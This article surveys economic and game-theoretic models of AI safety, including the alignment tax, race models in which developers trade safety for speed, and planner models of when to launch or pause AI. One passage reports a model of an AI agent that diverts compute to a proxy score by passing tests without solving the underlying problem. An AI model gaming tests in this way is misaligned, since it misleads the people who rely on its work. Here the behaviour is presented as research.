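# AI safety as a product of industry structure and governance

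## Two ways to treat AI safety in a model

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including irreversible catastrophes. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of how this effort might succeed or fail, which they use to judge policies such as testing rules, speed limits and subsidies. In these models, developers are the companies, laboratories and state projects that build advanced AI.

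A model can treat an AI system as equally hard to make safe whether one careful developer builds it or ten rivals do. On this view, the system has the same design and faults in either case, so engineers need the same tests and repairs, just as the number of airlines has no effect on the load a wing can bear. A model can also treat safety as dependent on competition. On this view, rivals lose customers to each other when they delay, so each of the ten tests for less time, and the system that reaches the public is more dangerous.

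A model can treat AI safety as *exogenous* or *endogenous*. If safety is exogenous, the modeller sets safety or risk as a given number or function that developers' incentives can't change. If it is endogenous, it results from the choices that developers, buyers and governments make within the model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, as endogenous. In their account, the danger depends on market structure, developers' resources and institutions, as well as technical matters.

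The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different quantities.

### What "alignment difficulty" can mean

People who say that alignment is hard may be referring to any of three things. The first is *required safety effort*, the work needed to keep a system of a given capability within a given level of risk. The second is *supplied safety effort*, the work that developers choose to do under their incentives and rules. The third is the resulting risk, which depends on whether the supplied effort meets the requirement.

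If a company halves its testing team to meet a launch date, the required effort stays the same, the supplied effort drops and the risk rises. If a researcher finds an equally effective test that takes less work, the required effort drops. An observer who sees only the resulting risk can't tell whether the required or the supplied effort changed, and the remedies are different.

There are good reasons to expect the safety effort that companies supply to depend on the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Many of the harms also fall on third parties rather than the developer's customers. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, though the same report finds little evidence on how well these work over the long term. The direction of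 the industry's effect on safety effort is less certain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of companies that build products on another company's model, finds that competition between those companies generally pushes their safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

### The alignment tax

The extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one is usually called the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk, where he credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* quotes his description of it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

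If there is no alignment tax, a developer gives up nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* puts the likely case somewhere between these extremes.

Safety measures can make an AI system less competitive. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes systems that perform worse than their rivals, systems that cost more and systems that arrive later. How much each disadvantage matters depends on the market. A six-month delay could ruin a developer where the first product wins but matter little where buyers mainly compare prices. So two developers can face the same technical requirement but have different commercial incentives to meet it.

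The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises two broad ways Christiano sees of dealing with the tax. The first is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them to coordinate. The second is to reduce it through technical research, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which appears beneath Christiano's own post about the talk, *ai alignment landscape*, places much of AI policy in the first category, as work that improves the world's ability to pay the tax.

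The word "tax" is ambiguous because it can mean the amount owed, which here is the effort required, or the amount paid, which is the effort supplied.

### Safety tax functions

The safety tax can change as a technology advances. In an October 2024 LessWrong post, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore replaced the single figure with a curve that gives the safety investment needed to avert the danger at each level of capability. He measures safety and capability in a common unit of inputs, such as dollars or researcher-months, and the safety tax is the ratio of safety to capability. A tax of 10 percent means ten cents of safety work for every dollar of capability work.

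Some problems are *once-and-done*, meaning that the required investment levels off after they are solved. Engineers solved the problem of noisy signals with error-correcting codes, and builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than the inventors had in mind. Other problems are *ongoing*. In computer security, each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack, so the required investment keeps rising. Most real cases mix the two. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, and particular security flaws often have clean fixes.

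Cotton-Barratt expects the ratio to start low, because a weak technology can do little damage, and to settle at some long-run level once nothing important remains to be discovered about capability or safety. In between, the technology is already dangerous but much of the safety research is not yet done, so the tax probably peaks during this period. He argues this from plausibility, and acknowledges that some technologies might have several peaks, or no peak above the long-run level.

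How hard it is for developers to keep funding safety depends above all on the peak level of spending required. If that peak is no more than 0.1 percent of capability spending, the world should manage fairly easily, but a peak of a thousand times capability spending would require very serious coordination. A sudden rise may also force developers to put almost all new work into safety for a while, and a short burst of spending may find more support than a long one. The long-run level is what competing developers must keep spending after the emergency has passed. Automated research could shift the whole curve by speeding up capability work and safety work unequally.

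Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager built a model in which one can calculate such a curve. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. With X for the compute spent on safety, Y for the compute spent on performance, and p for performance itself, their production functions are

s = A × X^α ÷ p^θ  and  p = B × Y^β.

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so that s = 19 means a 95 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure productivity, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Solving the first equation for X gives the required effort:

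X = (s × p^θ ÷ A)^(1/α).

The required safety tax is this amount divided by the compute that performance p needs, which is (p ÷ B)^(1/β). For a fixed level of safety, the tax is proportional to p^(θ/α − 1/β), so it rises as systems improve whenever θ is greater than α/β. If α = β = 0.5, doubling performance doubles the tax when θ is 1.5, leaves it unchanged when θ is 1, and halves it when θ is 0.5.

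Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be low or even negative in markets where buyers think only safe products perform well, such as self-driving cars. They also concede that researchers know far less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does. The smooth curve is a convenient simplification and cannot represent the mid-course peak that Cotton-Barratt expects.

### A shortfall of six percentage points

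Suppose developers have spent $1 billion on capability, and that keeping the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent at that level costs $100 million in safety work. The required tax is 10 percent. Under competition, the developers are willing to spend $40 million, or 4 percent, which leaves a shortfall of $60 million.

A government could close the gap with a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer equally, requiring each to spend the full 10 percent. Researchers could close it by finding methods that do the same job for $40 million, so developers would not have to spend more. Spending could also rise to 7 percent while better methods lower the requirement to 7 percent. If the requirement is still rising with capability at this point, developers could stay at a lower capability, where 4 percent is enough.

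Catastrophe doesn't follow automatically if nobody closes the gap, because safety is a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk people might tolerate. The 10 percent in the example belongs to the curve for a 1 percent risk. A payment of 4 percent might lie on the curve for a 5 percent risk or a 30 percent risk, depending on how far apart the curves are. They are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which is plausibly the case for AI.

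The arithmetic assumes that developers keep spending 4 percent after the researchers succeed, but they may not. If cheaper methods make the technology look less dangerous and spending falls to 2 percent, part of the gap reopens. A model that treats the supplied effort as a constant leaves out this effect.

### Developers' choices as a game

Modellers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how much safety effort the market supplies. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only their own. The *planner* is an imagined single decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. Modellers judge the market's choice by comparing it with the planner's.

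The *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a hazard of 1 percent a month amounts to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The figure is a little under 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has occurred in the earlier months. The *prize* is what a developer gains from leading, beyond what it would get by taking part. *Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead in speed or capability raises the chance of winning the prize. It ranges from a lottery, in which speed makes no difference, to a race that the first developer to arrive is nearly certain to win.

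The following example combines these, using invented numbers. Developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast. Each earns 25 for taking part, and the winner gets another 50. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins. Each fast developer adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing. The table gives expected payoffs, with A's first.

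| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A is fast** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 75 by going fast and keeps it with probability 0.8, for an expected payoff of 60, compared with 50 for being careful. If B goes fast, A expects 30 from going fast and 20 from being careful. Going fast has the higher expected payoff in both cases, and the same is true for B, so in equilibrium both go fast, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. A planner who counted only the two developers' payoffs would have both be careful, because their total would be 100 rather than 60. The case for being careful is stronger if the catastrophe also hurts the public.

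If the prize is less decisive, so that a lone fast developer wins it 70 percent of the time, going fast against a careful rival yields 48, less than the 50 from being careful. Being careful against a fast rival yields 32, more than the 30 from going fast too. Both developers therefore choose to be careful, and the risk falls to zero. They switch to being careful once a lone fast developer's chance of winning drops below 75 percent. Each fast developer adds 20 points of risk in both versions of the model, so the change in behavior comes from the contest rather than the technology.

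Researchers have used games like this for some years. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development as a possible collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them take care. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose between SAFE and UNSAFE over many rounds. UNSAFE is faster, and the teams share the market's benefits in proportion to their speed.

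### Which quantities the models let vary

Most models called endogenous vary only the safety effort that developers supply. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose their safety spending, X, while A, α and θ stay fixed regardless of the number of rivals. The same is true of an early race model by Armstrong and colleagues, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it. Teams choose a safety level between 0 and 1, and a fixed parameter represents how difficult the AI is to develop relative to making it fully safe.

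Some models combine the two approaches. Gan holds every laboratory's safety share at 5 percent of its compute and lets the laboratories choose only how fast to go. Risk is still endogenous, because a slower laboratory has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each capability level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose to race or pause while a safety threshold rises at a given speed, and the hazard grows with the distance between the most advanced system and that threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the rate of safety learning as exogenous and the same for all players, and proposes, as a natural extension, letting players choose how much to invest in raising it. Even then, the function that turns investment into learning would be exogenous, so adding rivals would change how much developers invest but not how much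 learning a given investment produces.

Models in which the requirement responds to the industry are rare. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, comes close in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). Firms in his model give computing capacity to an AI agent that values both the firm's profit and a proxy score, which it can earn, for instance, by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent can divert capacity to the proxy. When many agents do so, less useful AI work gets done, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so the agent has more reason to do it. But diversion also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss. That risk lowers expected profits but not the proxy score, so diversion becomes more attractive.

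An AI agent with the same objective therefore misbehaves more in some markets than in others, and the amount of checking needed to hold it to a given standard also varies. If all firms check more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. The mechanism depends on the agent weighing profit against its proxy in this way. Pinter took his illustrative magnitudes from language models' answers, so the size of the effect is close to a guess.

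He keeps the agent's objective fixed, but two other papers he discusses do not. Ely and Szentes (2025) modelled AI as self-propagating software under natural selection, and Chassang (2026) asked whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. In both, selection acts on the systems' objectives, and a developer trying to align them would face a different task in a different environment.

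## Models that take the risk as given

Many economic models of AI risk leave out rivalry, so nobody cuts corners to beat a competitor. The modeller fixes how dangerous a technology is, and a planner decides whether to use it, how fast to adopt it, when to launch it or how much to spend on making it safer. Modellers use this set-up to work out how much danger would be worth accepting. Their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent, for reasons unrelated to the AI industry.

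### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises consumption per person at a rate g each year, and each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. A planner chooses T, the number of years to use AI. Consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The model treats these T years as a single moment, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant forever.

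The choice depends on v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI costs δ × v in expected lost life and gains g in growth, so the planner carries on until

v = g ÷ δ.

Suppose AI delivers 10 percent growth. If δ is 1 percent, the first year brings a loss of 6 percent and a gain of 10 percent, so the planner starts. If δ is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

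A planner who does start will stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk.

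The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and v at 6, a person today already enjoys six sevenths of the welfare that unlimited consumption could provide.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings permanent benefits. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

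| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1 percent figure is easy to check. If the economy would otherwise not grow, unlimited consumption would be worth a one-in-seven risk, because welfare would otherwise be a seventh below its maximum. But ordinary growth would make up half of that shortfall in present-value terms, so the risk worth taking falls to one in fourteen, or about 7.1 percent.

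Longer lives raise the risk a planner will accept far more than greater wealth does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. They can reverse the effect of caring about the distant future. With γ at 2, a planner who discounts the future very little accepts a risk of only 3.1 percent in exchange for unlimited consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the same planner accepts 91 percent.

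Jones admits that *The AI Dilemma* leaves out investment in safety, and that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. Houlden's 2024 extension of the paper includes the option of pausing for safety work, and in the corrected calculations, from 2025, a pause is optimal in some cases.

### Learning about the harm

Jones's planner knows δ from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the dangers of a technology over time. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually, usually at an increasing pace. Delay is more attractive if some of the damage would be hard to reverse, because waiting preserves options that a disaster would eliminate.

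They also find, counterintuitively, that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. As the technology becomes more useful, its misuse also becomes more harmful.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt the technology inefficiently. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough to fix this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative policy advice as slower deployment, perhaps through a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. Firms' incentives in this model affect how much of the economy is exposed to the technology, rather than making the technology itself more dangerous, as they can in a race.

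### Choosing a launch date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average unless it has more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If success would add only 20 years, that limit falls to 33 percent.

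The 97 percent figure is far above most of Jones's because the benefit in Bostrom's model is a remaining life 35 times as long, which he at first treats as 35 times as valuable, while Jones's planner mostly gains consumption.

Waiting is better than either extreme if safety research is making progress. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r. The launch date that maximises expected life-years is

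t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Suppose a planner faces a 50 percent risk today and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, so that r is 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. A person can expect 40 more years of life if nobody ever launches, 700 if the planner launches immediately and about 910 if the planner waits. But about 21 percent of the people alive today die before the launch if the planner waits.

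By then the risk has fallen to 19 percent, and another year of research would cut it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of the population would die in that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2 percent of the population would lose their chance of a very long life. The gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss, so the planner launches.

The starting risk, p₀, affects only the launch date, not the risk at launch. Substituting the launch date into the expression for risk gives (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), which doesn't contain p₀. A planner who starts with a risk of 80 percent therefore also launches when the risk is 19 percent, but after 13.8 years.

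The rate of safety progress matters more, and Bostrom takes it as given. Suppose that developers in a race moved researchers from safety to product work, so that risk fell by 5 percent a year instead of 10 percent. A planner starting at a 50 percent risk would wait 8.8 years, almost as long as before, but would launch at a risk of 32 percent. The formula works for either rate but doesn't predict which one a given industry will produce.

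In Bostrom's model, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about the first four months and 25 percent for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage is often months or a few years, and hurrying through the earlier stage to reach it can be worthwhile. Older and sicker people gain most from an early launch because they have the least time to wait. Häggström, who was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65, rejects this as accelerationism in his reply, *Full speed ahead*.

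Bostrom warns that he has treated the launch date as something somebody can choose. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months, so no single developer could wait 9.4 years and still launch first.

A modeller can account for a rival without modelling its choices, by giving the planner a deadline. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives one laboratory 30 months to reach a very advanced system. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the other 12 represent the laboratory's lead over a rival. The laboratory must also keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. Without protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At Gan's central estimate of research productivity, this takes about 17 months even if the laboratory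 devotes all of its computing power to safety. If productivity is less than 57 percent of that estimate, no policy can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

This calculation treats the 12 months as fixed. A real rival might slow down when the leader does, or speed up to take advantage, and either response would change how long the leader could wait.

### Paying for safety

A planner can also spend money to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this value could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, provided that the spending reduces the risk. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during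 the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In his full model, most cases justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if the planner puts no value on future generations.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and work out how a planner's safety effort changes as society gets richer. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A. The planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky methods. The yearly hazard is

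k × A^α × x^β,

where k, α and β are constants. Better technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would become safer over time.

At first people are poor and the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption adds little to welfare and the future is more valuable, so the planner gives up more and more. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls towards zero fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, by analogy with pollution that worsens and then improves as countries grow rich.

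In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the present hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people spend less time in the dangerous period. Stopping technology at its present level would keep the hazard constant forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

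The authors acknowledge limits to this argument for speed. The argument assumes that safety tools and policies keep pace with everything else. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards improve on their old schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. The effect of speed is also ambiguous if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

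The model only partly takes the risk as given, since safety effort responds to wealth, but a planner alone chooses that effort. In a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. The model's wealthy planner can be cautious partly because it has no rivals to fear.

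Actual spending suggests that the objection matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation. Even so, the estimate is far below 1 percent of American GDP, which is more than $200 billion. A planner's model can show that society spends too little, but it can't explain why.

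### If nobody can do it safely

Who makes the decision can matter even without a race. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a forerunner of Bostrom's timing model, suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a larger risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to launch when they would otherwise hold back.

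In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it makes almost no difference who builds a superintelligence. As Bostrom describes their view, the prospects of aligning one are so poor that creating it means almost certain doom. If so, no developer can currently make the safety effort required, and it hardly matters how hard a developer tries. To use invented numbers, a careful company might face a 97 percent risk and a reckless one 99 percent, and neither should go ahead.

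They propose that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with help from genetically enhanced researchers. On this reading, they claim only that the problem is too hard for people now, not that it can never be solved.

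Rivalry still affects whether anyone builds the system, so the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has to be global. In the usual race developers want to win, but a developer who agreed with them would not, because the system would be equally fatal whoever built it. The ban is aimed at developers who think the danger is much smaller.

Bostrom replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone alive today will die anyway, of age and disease. But in his model, a planner facing a 99 percent starting risk and no safety progress never launches. If research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the planner launches after 15.9 years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast alignment research can progress. It is also about whose lives count, since Bostrom leaves out future generations.

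### What a planner can choose

The models give the planner different policy levers and hold different things fixed.

| Model | What the planner chooses | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, on growth and risk | Whether to use AI, and for how long | The risk from each year of use |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast to adopt AI | The harm the technology can do |
| Bostrom | The launch date | The starting risk and the rate of safety progress |
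| Gan, on ceilings and deadlines | How to divide computing power | The lead over the rival |
| Jones, on safety spending | The safety budget | How much protection money buys |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How much consumption to give up for safety | The growth rate and the protection each sacrifice buys |

These models have a single decision-maker, so they cannot represent policies that change how developers affect one another. For example, a government could break up a large developer or let two merge, reduce the reward for being first, or require developers to show each other their test results. The models also leave out restrictions on open weights, the publication of an AI model's parameters for anyone to run and modify.

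Bostrom's model also doesn't distinguish a common rule from one developer's restraint, because when its planner pauses for a year, the whole world pauses. If only one company out of five pauses for a year, the other four may carry on, and the pause may add very little safety. Economists including Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have added strategic rivals to the choice between speed and safety.

### When the simplification does no harm

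Leaving rivals out makes it easier to see what drives a result. When Jones raises γ from 1 to 2, the acceptable risk falls from about 35 percent to 4.9 percent, and the drop can only come from how people value consumption. In a model with five competing companies, raising γ would also alter how hard they raced, and the two effects would be difficult to separate. Jones uses his numbers to show what a decision about shutting AI down depends on, not to settle whether society should do it.

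The simplification is also accurate if institutions change the risk very little, for example because most of it comes from technical limits. How small the change must be depends on the decision. In Jones's model, a planner with γ at 2 who expects 10 percent growth accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent. This planner would go ahead in either case if a careful industry created a 1 percent risk and a racing one 3 percent, and would refuse in either case if the risks were 20 and 40 percent. But if they were 3 and 8 percent, the planner should accept the careful industry's AI and refuse the racing industry's, and a single fixed number would hide the difference. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29 percent, and the decision would depend on the type of industry when the risks were 20 and 40 percent instead.

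The state of the industry can matter a great deal even when it doesn't change the decision. In the first case the planner goes ahead regardless, but the race adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding that added risk would be worth $200,000 to each person.

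## How a race lowers the safety developers choose

A planner who fears an AI disaster can slow down or spend more on safety, but a developer with the same fear may do neither because a rival could overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a short mathematical model, which researchers have extended or criticised in many later models of AI races.

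### The parts of the model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's talent, money and other resources give it a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team dislikes a rival's win. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Because e measures the loss from a rival's safe win relative to the loss from a disaster, it is lower when teams are friendlier or think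 a disaster would be worse.

### Why the leader cuts safety

When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − D, and its expected payoff from winning is then about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

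(1 − e) × s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e.

The leader gains nothing by lowering safety below this limit, since it would win anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. It therefore chooses a safety level of D ÷ e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule.

If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up expects a payoff of 0.2 from losing and no more than 0.2 from undercutting the leader. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from undercutting, so it would undercut. If the lead is only 0.05, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

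Both teams would prefer a safer race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an expected payoff of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. If both agreed to full safety, their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the runner-up could then raise its own to almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement and lowering its safety to just under 0.8.

### What makes the race more dangerous

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. The higher µ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. They also compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster. Each row after the first changes one feature of the first row.

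| | Teams know nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity rises to 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ rises to 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, reducing enmity between teams or raising µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, never increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge, since extra teams usually make the race more dangerous.

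As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams but 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take large risks in this setting, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Later models treat the number of developers differently. According to Gan's summary of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

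The effect of information is the model's most surprising result. Teams that know nobody's capability all choose the same safety level, because nothing distinguishes them. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

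s = µ ÷ (e × n),

with a maximum of 1. For the two teams in the first row this comes to 1, and for the five teams in the last row it comes to 0.4.

A race can be more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on µ and e. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak, and the chance of that falls quickly as µ rises. When capabilities are public, a dangerous winner requires only that the second team be close to the first, and the chance of that falls more slowly.

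Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They suggest that sharing information can help when µ and enmity are low, and that secrecy can help when they are higher, though secrecy may also damage the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

### The jump in the prize

If two teams have exactly the same capability and both know it, the lead is zero, so the rule D ÷ e gives a safety level of zero. This is true even if both teams think a disaster would be a hundred times worse than losing. The result is so extreme because, under the scoring rule, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory.

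*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), an online post written partly with Nuño Sempere, compares this jump in payoffs to a cliff. A team at the edge can greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety very slightly, so it always does. If the chance of winning rises smoothly instead, a small cut in safety improves it only slightly.

In the post's smoother model, a team should move resources from safety to capability only if

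A developer in a race gains by lowering safety when the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the proportional loss it expects if the rival wins. The larger that expected loss, the more safety the developer can give up for the same rise in its chance of winning and still gain.

Suppose a cut in safety work lowers the chance of a safe AI by 10 percent and raises the team's chance of winning by 20 percent. Because the first change is half the second, the cut is worthwhile only if the team's expected payoff from a rival's win is less than half its expected payoff from its own. If the rival is very careful, the team loses little or even gains when the rival wins, so it should put more into safety.

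The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win. A commenter corrected the post's calculation for a team that doesn't mind who builds a safe AI. Under the example's assumptions, that team should cut safety only if its chance of winning is below a quarter, no matter how reckless the rival is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs but replace the certain win with a probability. If one team's score is higher by k, it wins with probability

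1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × k)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the original one.

When two teams are equally capable, a team that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by m × ε ÷ 4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = 2 ÷ (m × e), again capped at 1. The table shows the results when e is 0.5.

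| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Safety that equal rivals choose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

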